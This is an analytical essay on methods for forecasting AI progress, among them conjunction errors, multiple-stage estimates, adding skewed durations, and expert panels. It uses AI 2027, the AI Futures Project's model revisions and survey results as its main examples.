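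If success at one step makes success at the next less likely, multiplying the separate estimates instead gives too high an answer.

### Detailed stories and long lists

People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second scenario cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the suspension. Yet the analysts gave it an average probability of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which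 made it easier to imagine.

The conjunction fallacy, named by Tversky and Kahneman, is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* can lead readers to make it, because details that make the plot more convincing also make it less probable.

Breaking an event into a list distorts judgement in a different way. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to sort a failure into its possible causes. They showed people a tree for a car that will not start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version missing three branches.

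| Branches missing | Average estimate for "all other problems" | Estimate that would cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Starter, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel, other engine faults | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column gives the total that people with the full tree assigned to the branches missing from the other trees. People with an incomplete tree noticed only a small part of what was missing, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Splitting a branch in two also raised the total that people assigned to it.

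Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results, support theory, in 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Spelling out the parts of a description usually increases its support. In one of their studies, Stanford students put the chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

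Each step that an outcome requires is a way for it to fail, so support theory predicts that listing more steps will make failure seem more likely, even if the added steps were already implicit. Listing more ways to succeed should have the opposite effect. This may be why the people interviewed for *AI 2027*'s multipliers gave separate speed-ups whose product was far larger than their direct estimates of the overall speed-up.

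A forecaster's sense that a list is nearly complete is weak evidence that it is. When Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch estimated how long AI would take to master each remaining coding skill, "anything else" made up between 9% and 20% of their totals. That may be enough, but people whose fault trees lacked half the specific causes gave similar shares to "all other problems".

### Nate Silver's six stages

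In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one, and so about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* criticizes Silver's figures for the late stages, which apparently did not allow for how much passing the earlier ones would reveal about Trump's strength. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but traders in prediction markets put it at about 75%, because they had seen him win repeatedly and now thought he was stronger. This criticism is more specific than pointing to the surprising result, which would not by itself refute a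 2% forecast.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that Trump's rivals faced similar hurdles. Applying Silver's method to all 17 candidates would give each of them less than a 2% chance of winning. Those chances would add up to only 27%, although somebody had to win.

Silver later acknowledged that the 2% was his subjective estimate and did not come from a statistical model, as Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so he had little history to fit a model to. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) reproduces a passage in which Silver judged that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. Six stages at 70% each give 12%, so underestimating each stage by 20 percentage points, an error that would be hard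 to notice at any single stage, makes the product more than seven times too small.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. The Arbital article on it attributes the error both to unconditional estimates and to people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance, the chain has a 90% chance, but a forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step will arrive at 35%. A sceptic can lower the answer further by dividing the same path into more steps. Even a forecaster who knows the multiplication rule may not imagine the earlier successes vividly enough to update as much as they would if those successes happened. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

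That goes too far, because the multiplication rule is correct and the errors are in the inputs. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends staged estimates as a way to think through what has to happen and to avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that he wanted it to work, and that he had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up.

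Kaufman also observes that businesses routinely use staged estimates to predict how many potential customers will buy, with fairly good results. A shop can count how many of the people who put something in their basket go on to pay, so its figure for that stage is automatically conditional on reaching the previous one. AI forecasters have no such count of automated coders that went on to become automated researchers.

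### Ten steps to transformative AI

The best-known use of the method in AI forecasting is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work at or below human cost, with the limit set at $25 an hour.

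| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the events above it |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 to do an hour of human work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widely available | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail progress | 90% |
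| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated being accused of a multiple-stage fallacy. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but argued that they had made their figures conditional. For example, they would have given the growth in chip production a probability much lower than 46% if they had not assumed the earlier advances in AI. Their ten figures have a geometric mean of 58%. Raising that to 79% would bring the product to 10%.

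Some readers still thought that certain figures were based too closely on today's world. The estimate for depressions started from a rate of about 0.5% a year, though an economy close to having cheap, general AI might be much less prone to them. The estimate for war relied on Taiwan's present importance in chipmaking, though an earlier step assumes an enormous expansion of chip production. One of the two forecasters conceded that the estimated risk from Taiwan might therefore be too high.

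These corrections affect the total less than the technical steps do. Removing all five derailment risks would raise the total only from 0.4% to 1.1%. But suppose the algorithms in the first step would make each of the next four steps 80% likely, because better learning, cheaper operation and better robots all come from the same advances. The total would then be 9%, even with the original derailment risks.

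Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the structure of the estimate as well as its numbers. Many of the listed conditions make transformative AI easier but are not strictly necessary. Very good algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and a war could delay AI without pushing it past 2043. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve quantities exceeds its average by requiring each quantity to exceed its own average. If the quantities are independent, the chance that all five exceed their averages is 1 in 32, but the chance that the sum exceeds its average is 1 in 2.

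Sanders replied that the estimate used conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that this did not meet the objection. In the analogy, even perfect conditional probabilities would give 1 in 32, because they would correctly answer a question other than the one that matters. The objection applies less to the individual steps. Sanders explained that the 16% for operating cost already averages over a wide range of computing needs, and that the figure for war is the chance of avoiding a war severe enough to delay AI beyond 2043. Christiano also withdrew part of his criticism of the 16%, since the essay does consider algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

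Forecasters of automated research also have to decide which strengths can make up for which weaknesses. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, excellent research taste can make up for a shortage of experiments. A forecast that required both excellent taste and abundant experiments would be too pessimistic in the way Christiano describes.

Sanders and Christiano agreed that they differed most on how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders expected that automating half the work of a 400-person company would be like having 800 employees, which would be useful but not transformative, because the remaining work and the supply of chips would hold back progress. Christiano thought that automating research would radically shorten the path to everything else. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, which gives Christiano's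 view some support. This finding is also a reason to give later steps high probabilities conditional on earlier ones, since reaching one step helps bring about the next.

### Routes that skip a stage

Multiplying along a chain counts only the futures in which every step happens. The full probability of reaching a goal also includes the futures that get there without a particular step:

P(goal) = P(step) × P(goal given step) + P(no step) × P(goal given no step)

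Trump skipped a stage in this sense. He won enough delegates in the primaries to avoid the contested convention that was Silver's sixth stage.

The second term can dominate when the main route is unlikely. A commenter on the ten-step estimate asked why it listed five kinds of event that could derail AI progress and none that could restore it. Progress might recover through an international race, an investment boom, or an expensive superhuman AI that supplied the missing breakthroughs. If each has a 5% chance, at least one happens in 14% of the futures that would otherwise miss the deadline. Those are 99% of all futures, so the total rises from 0.4% to 14%. Even a 1% chance for each would raise it to about 3%.

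The commenter accepted that rescue is harder than derailment if the technology would otherwise arrive decades late. But one of the forecasters agreed that they had assigned no probability to rescue, and that including it would be reasonable and would give much higher estimates.

*AI 2027* defines its stages to prevent skipping. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat coding as part of AI research, so a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) cannot arrive before a superhuman coder (SC). They give a 15% probability to a single advance producing both, in which case the transition from SC to SAR takes no time. However, research can still accelerate before SC. An AI with superb research taste but mediocre coding skills could make human engineers far more productive without replacing them, and a forecast that started the acceleration at SC would then date it too late.

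Progress may also continue by a route that the model leaves out. In its adjusted forecast, the AI Futures Project raised the chance of artificial superintelligence (ASI) within three years of automated coding from 43% to 60%, mainly to allow for AI's help with chips and the wider economy. This is equivalent to assuming that about three in ten of the simulations that were too slow would have reached ASI in time.

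### Adding durations

*AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast gives most weight to how long each step takes. The three steps from SC to ASI have medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole period, from March 2027 to April 2028, is 13 months. Both figures are correct, because the medians of skewed distributions don't generally add up to the median of the total.

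Suppose, for example, that each of two steps is equally likely to take one, three or nine months, independently of the other. Each step has a median of three months, so the medians add up to six. The nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months, so the median total is ten. It is higher than six because at least one step takes nine months in five of the nine combinations, even though each step has only a one in three chance of taking that long.

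*AI 2027*'s steps are much more lopsided than this. The step from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has a 10th percentile about three months below its median and a 90th percentile more than five years above it. The final step is even more lopsided, with a median of about two months and a 90th percentile of over 100 years. Including it moves the median date by five months, from November 2027 to April 2028, which is more than the step's own median.

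The 10th percentiles do not add up either. Those for the three steps total less than three weeks, but the 10th percentile for all three together is about three months, because a quick result is fairly likely at one step but much less likely at three in a row. Averages, unlike medians, can always be added, but they would be useless here because a few simulated futures in which the last step takes thousands of years would largely determine them.

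### When one slow step makes the next one slow

The size of the gap between 9 and 13 months depends on how closely the steps' lengths are related. Suppose that both steps in the two-step example always take the same time. The possible totals are then 2, 6 and 18 months, and the median is 6 months, which equals the sum of the steps' medians. But the chances of the extreme totals, 2 and 18 months, each rise from one in nine to one in three.

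In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland set a correlation of 0.8 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) between the human-only time from SC to SAR and the time from an AI that matches the company's median researcher to SAR. The second time determines their estimate for SAR to SIAR, which feeds into the estimate for ASI. When the first step is slow, the later steps therefore tend to be slow too.

A rough reconstruction from the published intervals suggests that the median total time for the three steps would be about two years if their durations were independent and nine months if they were perfectly correlated. The published median of 13 months is much closer to the second figure. Someone who accepted the estimate for each step but treated the steps as independent would expect a takeoff almost twice as long.

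Some durations can move in opposite directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that if the first SC has unusually good research taste, it probably arrived longer after the AI that matched the median researcher, and is closer to a SAR. A longer time before SC therefore tends to go with a shorter time after it, and treating the two as independent would exaggerate the uncertainty about their total.

An estimate for a later step may also apply only to some futures. FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of one year for SAR to SIAR, conditional on SAR arriving in 2027. With SC arriving in March of that year, the estimate covers only futures in which the first step, from SC to SAR, takes less than ten months. If slow steps tend to follow slow steps, one year is too short for the remaining futures, and adding it to a two-year first step would give a date for SIAR that is too early.

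### Does early automation mean a faster takeoff?

The same issue arises between the date of automated coding and the speed of what follows. In the December 2025 model, takeoffs at least as steep as *AI 2027*'s make up 17% of all simulations but 35% of those that reach SC in 2027.

A forecaster who ignored this link would underestimate the probability of an early and steep takeoff by about half. Suppose SC has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027. Multiplying by the unconditional 17% gives a 1.7% chance of both SC in 2027 and a steep takeoff, but multiplying by the correct conditional figure, 35%, gives 3.5%. On this model, someone who saw SC arrive in 2027 should also roughly double their probability of a steep takeoff.

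The AI Futures Project gives two causes for the link. First, some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after SC, so a simulation that draws a high value for one of them reaches SC early and has a fast takeoff. Second, the forecasters assume that coding and research taste improve together. This is plausible, since both skills may benefit from the same advances in training, but it is a judgement they put into the model. The rise from 17% to 35% follows from their assumptions and is not independent evidence for them.

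Kokotajlo doubts the link, because companies that automate coding late will have accumulated more computing power. If computing power doubled every year, a company that automated coding in 2032 would have 32 times as much as in 2027. He also expects the first successful methods to use that power inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement.

How much those chips would help depends on why automation was late. If the AI needed 32 times as much computing power to run, the company could run no more copies than it could have in 2027, and the takeoff would start no faster unless the AI quickly became more efficient. If the delay came from a missing idea, the company would already have the chips when someone found it, and Kokotajlo's argument would be much stronger. He has not estimated the size of the effect, and said in December 2025 that he wanted to think about it more.

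## How are estimates bounded where data are missing?

Nobody has observed a step beyond automated coding, so forecasters can't base estimates of the later transitions on past cases. Instead, they widen their intervals, ask outsiders, correct a model's output by hand, or check what would have to happen before a predicted date. Some of these methods narrow the estimates considerably, while others mostly reflect how little anyone knows.

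### A range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years

The widest interval in *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast is for the step from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this step would take 2.4 to 1,000,000 years if only humans did the research. With AI doing the research, the interval runs from about four days to more than a century of calendar time.

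An interval this wide excludes almost nothing, but the distribution behind it is more informative. The median is 95 human-only years, or about two months of calendar time. Rebuilding the distribution from the published inputs gives roughly a one in three chance that the step takes more than a calendar year, and a one in five chance that it takes more than ten calendar years. These are the relevant figures for judging whether superintelligence would follow quickly.

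The estimates are also less cautious than the width of the interval suggests, because the simulation held the progress multipliers fixed. If the multipliers for SIAR and ASI were a fifth as large, the chance that the step takes more than a year would rise from a third to almost a half. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

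### A second opinion

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for estimates of the first two steps. Four people answered for the step from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and three for the step from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).

| Estimate, in years (80% interval) | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
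| SC to SAR, calendar time | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 (0 to 2.1) |
| SAR to SIAR, human-only time | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 (1.75 to 27) |
| SAR to SIAR, calendar time | 0.3 (0.04 to about 5.6) | 1 (0.1 to 2.1) |

Compared with the authors, FutureSearch expected the transition from SAR to SIAR to require less human work but more calendar time. Its medians were 11.5 years of work done in one year, which requires an average speed-up of about 12. The authors' medians were 19 years of work done in 0.3 years, which requires about 63. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the gap is large enough to show that the two groups disagreed mainly about how much AI would accelerate research.

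FutureSearch's forecasters had no data that the authors lacked, and three people's estimates are weak evidence about a 90th percentile. Their upper limits are also low partly because they assumed that SAR arrives in 2027, which excludes slower futures. They considered the same milestones as the authors and estimated calendar times two or three times as long, but the difference doesn't show which group is right.

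### Adjusting a model's output

Forecasters seldom adopt their model's output unchanged. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Lifland moved his median for an automated coder (AC) from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085.

An undiscovered mistake could make a date too late as easily as too early, so a forecaster needs a reason to adjust in one direction. Lifland cited his experience with the previous model. Its median for SC was December 2028, but he had chosen 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked better. Corrections to that model had also mostly made its dates later, which is some reason to expect the next correction to do the same. But no SC had arrived yet, so Lifland was judging his old adjustment by his newer views, and those changed again in November 2026, when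 he moved his median for SAR earlier, to 2027.

He adjusted his takeoff estimate in the other direction, towards a faster takeoff. He expected unknown mistakes to slow takeoff too, but thought that AI's help with chips and the wider economy outweighed them.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened both tails. He allowed for earlier dates because of his intuition and some private information, and for later dates out of general caution. His forecast left a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence (AGI) even in 2050.

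Halstead's adjustments in August 2026 were more mechanical. The model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead considered these estimates too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%. Halstead also set a maximum time from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in each simulation, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A quarter of the simulations also had a minimum of six months.

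The effect is easy to calculate. A takeoff of more than five years survives only if the simulation drew the ten-year cap or no cap, so its probability is halved. The probability of more than ten years falls to a quarter of its former value, and the probability of less than six months falls to three-quarters. If the model gave a 30% chance of a takeoff longer than five years and a 20% chance of one shorter than six months, both would become 15%. (Halstead then reweighted the simulations to match the adjusted dates for AC, which changes the final figures somewhat.)

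The caps stand in for AI's help in designing and making chips, which the model omits. Halstead thought that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so halving their probability is a mild correction. The floor allows for steps that must happen one after another. The group had recently found that it had overlooked one such step, the time needed to retrain a model with new algorithms, and suspected there were others. These reasons justify the direction of each adjustment but not its exact size, and two, five and ten years are simply round numbers. A critic can still replace these numbers and recalculate, which isn't possible with a general feeling that the model is wrong.

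### How long a trend may last

The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb for how far to extend a trend: expect it to last about as long as it has lasted already. The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. A trend that has lasted T years then has this chance of lasting at least t more:

P = T / (T + t)

Under this rule, a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. METR's time horizon trend went back almost seven years in December 2025, so it had an even chance of continuing until late 2032. The 80% interval for its remaining life ran from about nine months to 63 years. Its chance of lasting another 30 years was 19%, which is consistent with the group's remark that it would not confidently extrapolate the trend for thirty years, although some of its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

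The rule's estimate depends on what counts as the trend. Horizons began growing faster only in 2024. At that pace, public models would need about two years and seven months more to reach the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo associates with AC. If the fast trend is three years old, the rule gives it a 54% chance of lasting that long. At a public lecture in November 2026, Christiano called another ten years of progress before any slowdown "reasonably likely", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If the trend is deep learning as a whole and began in 2012, the rule gives it a 58% chance of lasting another ten years.

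However, people tend to notice trends when they are steep, rather than at random moments, and often know something about what drives them, such as how many chip factories are under construction. The rule ignores this knowledge. It also doesn't indicate whether a trend will break upwards or downwards, and the horizon trend's last break was upwards. The rule is a sensible check on forecasts that extend a short trend for decades, but it is little help in choosing between 2028 and 2031.

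### Leaving out deliberate delay

Forecasters can remove some uncertainty by changing the question. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026, when all its forecasters began to assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Some of them already assumed this, although the group's documentation implied the opposite.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI could technically reach SAR during 2027, and a 30% chance of a deliberate delay long enough to prevent it. The chance that SAR actually arrives in 2027 is then 35%. A reader who saw only the 35% could not tell whether the forecaster doubted the technology or expected governments to step in. The combined figure would also be a poor guide to whether to slow down, since it already includes a guess about whether that will happen. A forecast that alarms people may also help cause the delay.

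The drawback is that if a company or government has slowed development by the forecast date, nobody can score the forecast without estimating how fast development would otherwise have proceeded.

### Working backwards from a date

Another way to test a prediction is to ask what would have to be true at each earlier date. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt examined this prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. To make the claim checkable, he first interpreted powerful AI as AI that could do virtually all AI research, the remote part of scientific work at most companies, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

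Greenblatt then took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, compressed it to 60% of its length, and counted back from March 2027.

| Date | What AI would have to do inside the company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Starting point | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
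| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research | |
| March 2027 | Meet the full definition of powerful AI | |

METR's trend at the time pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt halved benchmark horizons to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks, which gives eight hours. Three months of work is about 500 hours, over 60 times as long, so the prediction could come true only if progress outpaced the trend within a year.

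Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. He considered several ways it could happen and thought each unlikely. AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate engineering, companies might learn to scale up reinforcement learning properly, or time horizons might rise sharply within the next two doublings. A major algorithmic breakthrough was also possible, but he thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in automating software engineering happen about once every ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 16 months to March 2027 is about 12%, and one that came near the end would leave no time to exploit it. Greenblatt did not derive his 6% this way, but it is compatible with this calculation.

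The method works well against a date that is too early, because it turns a distant claim into several nearer ones. It is weaker when the nearer signs disagree. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, well above what the table requires for September, which put Anthropic's prediction ahead of schedule. But METR's longest horizon for a public model in November was 27 hours, or 13.5 after Greenblatt's halving. That is far short of many months, and it put the prediction far behind. As Mowshowitz points out, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so one of the trend-breakers Greenblatt dismissed was more plausible than he thought.

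### Asking panels

Where data are missing, researchers can at least collect opinions systematically. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

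The survey then asked for the same probability assuming that AI was outperforming human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. A superforecaster whose estimate is 18% with such AI and 8% overall must think such AI has at most a 44% chance of arriving. The experts' estimate hardly moved, which suggests that they either expected such AI anyway or did not think it mattered much. This reasoning treats group medians as if they came from one person, and the groups were tiny, but it suggests that both sides should watch whether such AI arrives.

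No such observation led experts and superforecasters to agree on the consequences. Experts gave median probabilities above 18% for extreme events such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, while superforecasters gave medians below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups were partly considering different scenarios.

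The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about a broader milestone than automated research. To meet it, AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, be commercially available, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

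These dates are conditional on success, so they are earlier than the panel's overall forecast. Multiplying by the 80% chance of success puts the experts' overall probability at about 40% by 2050, and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel has a poor record on near-term questions. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey ended. The institute had found similar underestimates on earlier benchmarks. These underestimates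 are a reason to shift the panel's dates earlier, though they don't prove that it also underestimates progress on whole occupations, where skills that benchmarks don't measure matter more.

A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement among them. If the two are equal, the spread of the panel's combined forecast is about 1.4 times as wide as that of a typical member's forecast. A reader who consults only one expert will therefore see too narrow a range, even if that expert is candid about being unsure.

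Opinions can also be unstable. In a comment on the early 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one reader gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, then withdrew the statement after thinking it over and conceded that these views weren't very stable.

### Definitions and beliefs

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters gave much earlier dates than the panel had in the spring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. In a separate post, Mowshowitz put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would at least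 match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in the AI safety community, most people thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is less certain of an early date. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is fundamentally wrong about everything.

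| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals, affordable and on sale | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
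| Experts on the panel | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The wording of a survey question can shift forecast dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, while the median for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. The first milestone would seem to imply the second, or nearly so, so most of the 69-year gap must reflect how people respond to the question rather than what they believe about AI.

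Some of the gap between the panel and the November forecasters also comes from differing definitions. A company could have a SAR in its own data centre, at enormous cost, years before a panel agreed that affordable AI on the open market outperformed professionals in every desk job. Alexander separates these stages, and gives only even odds that, once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will be doing half of them within ten years.

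Differences in definition cannot explain the whole gap between the two groups' forecasts. TED-AI, which could automate 95% of remote jobs, resembles the panel's milestone fairly closely, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The median expert's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Even if a working system took five years to become cheap, reach the market and convince the panel, the forecasts would still be far apart. At least as of May, the two groups also disagreed about how fast AI will improve.

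The date of the survey matters because people's views were changing quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's average can shift merely because different people answered, a problem avoided by following the same person over time. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel gives Christiano's 2023 timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano attributes much of his recent change to AI's results in mathematics and computer science research and to METR's findings on Anthropic. The panel answered before either development. Mowshowitz changed his timelines only slightly after the METR report because he had expected roughly what it found.

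In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano explains that he has no quantitative model of an AI takeover and no reference class of similar events, so any probability for it is someone's subjective opinion. The same is largely true of estimates of the chance of superintelligence within a year.

His figure can still be compared with Mowshowitz's because their milestones lie on the same path. If SAR has a 45% chance of arriving in 2027, then a one in three chance of superintelligence over roughly the same period requires about a 74% chance that, once SAR arrives, AI reaches superintelligence before the period ends. Mowshowitz expects that step to be quick but worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The two could agree on when AI will automate research and still disagree about how soon superintelligence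 will follow.

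## How have the estimates held up?

The AI Futures Project has published corrections to its forecasts, so outsiders can follow how its estimates have fared. In December 2025 the group rebuilt its model, which pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder (SC) by about five years. During 2026 it compared *AI 2027* with events and found that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. In November 2026 the group brought its dates for automated research forward to 2027 because of evidence from inside Anthropic.

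### The December 2025 rebuild

The April 2025 forecasts used one model for the arrival of SC and another for what followed, and the rebuild merged them. In a single run with every input at Lifland's median, the old model gave an SC date of January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The same kind of run in the new model gave December 2031. January 2027 is the closer comparison because the new model also has superexponential growth.

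The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference among four changes.

| Change to the model | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before SC arrives | About 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | About 1 year |

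New evidence explains little of the delay. The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted, which accounts for 0.6 years, and even that figure leaves out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did, so it could have made much of the correction in April 2025.

The two-year item includes an assumption that the group hadn't realised it was making. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast for as long as the help lasted. But faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Suppose that growth in staff and computing power normally just offsets the rising difficulty, so that software improves threefold a year, and that AI then permanently doubles research effort. With Lifland's December estimate of how quickly difficulty rises, software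 would improve at twice its usual rate at first, 1.5 times after a year, 1.3 times after two years and 1.1 times after five. The company's lead over where it would otherwise have been would level off at about two years, whereas in the old model it would have gained an extra year of progress every year.

The rest of the two-year item comes from a revised estimate of how much AI helps before SC. The old model assumed that an AI halfway to SC already provided a large part of an SC's speed-up. About half of the difference between the old and new values came from the coding error in the multiplier formula, and the other half came from a deliberate choice of formula that the group later considered too optimistic.

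An August 2026 update made further corrections. The model had treated present progress as if humans alone were producing it, which was reasonable while AI contributed little. As AI's contribution grew, this shortcut made the model underestimate how much effective compute each increase in time horizons required, and so predict an automated coder (AC) too early. The update also added the time needed to retrain models, which slowed the predicted takeoff.

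These mistakes all made the forecasts too fast, and each correction looks sound by itself. But the largest correction lowered the estimated benefit from AI before it can automate coding, and within a year METR's findings at Anthropic suggested that this benefit was much larger than the corrected estimate. Inspecting a model can reveal a bug or a missing term, but not whether the remaining guesses are right.

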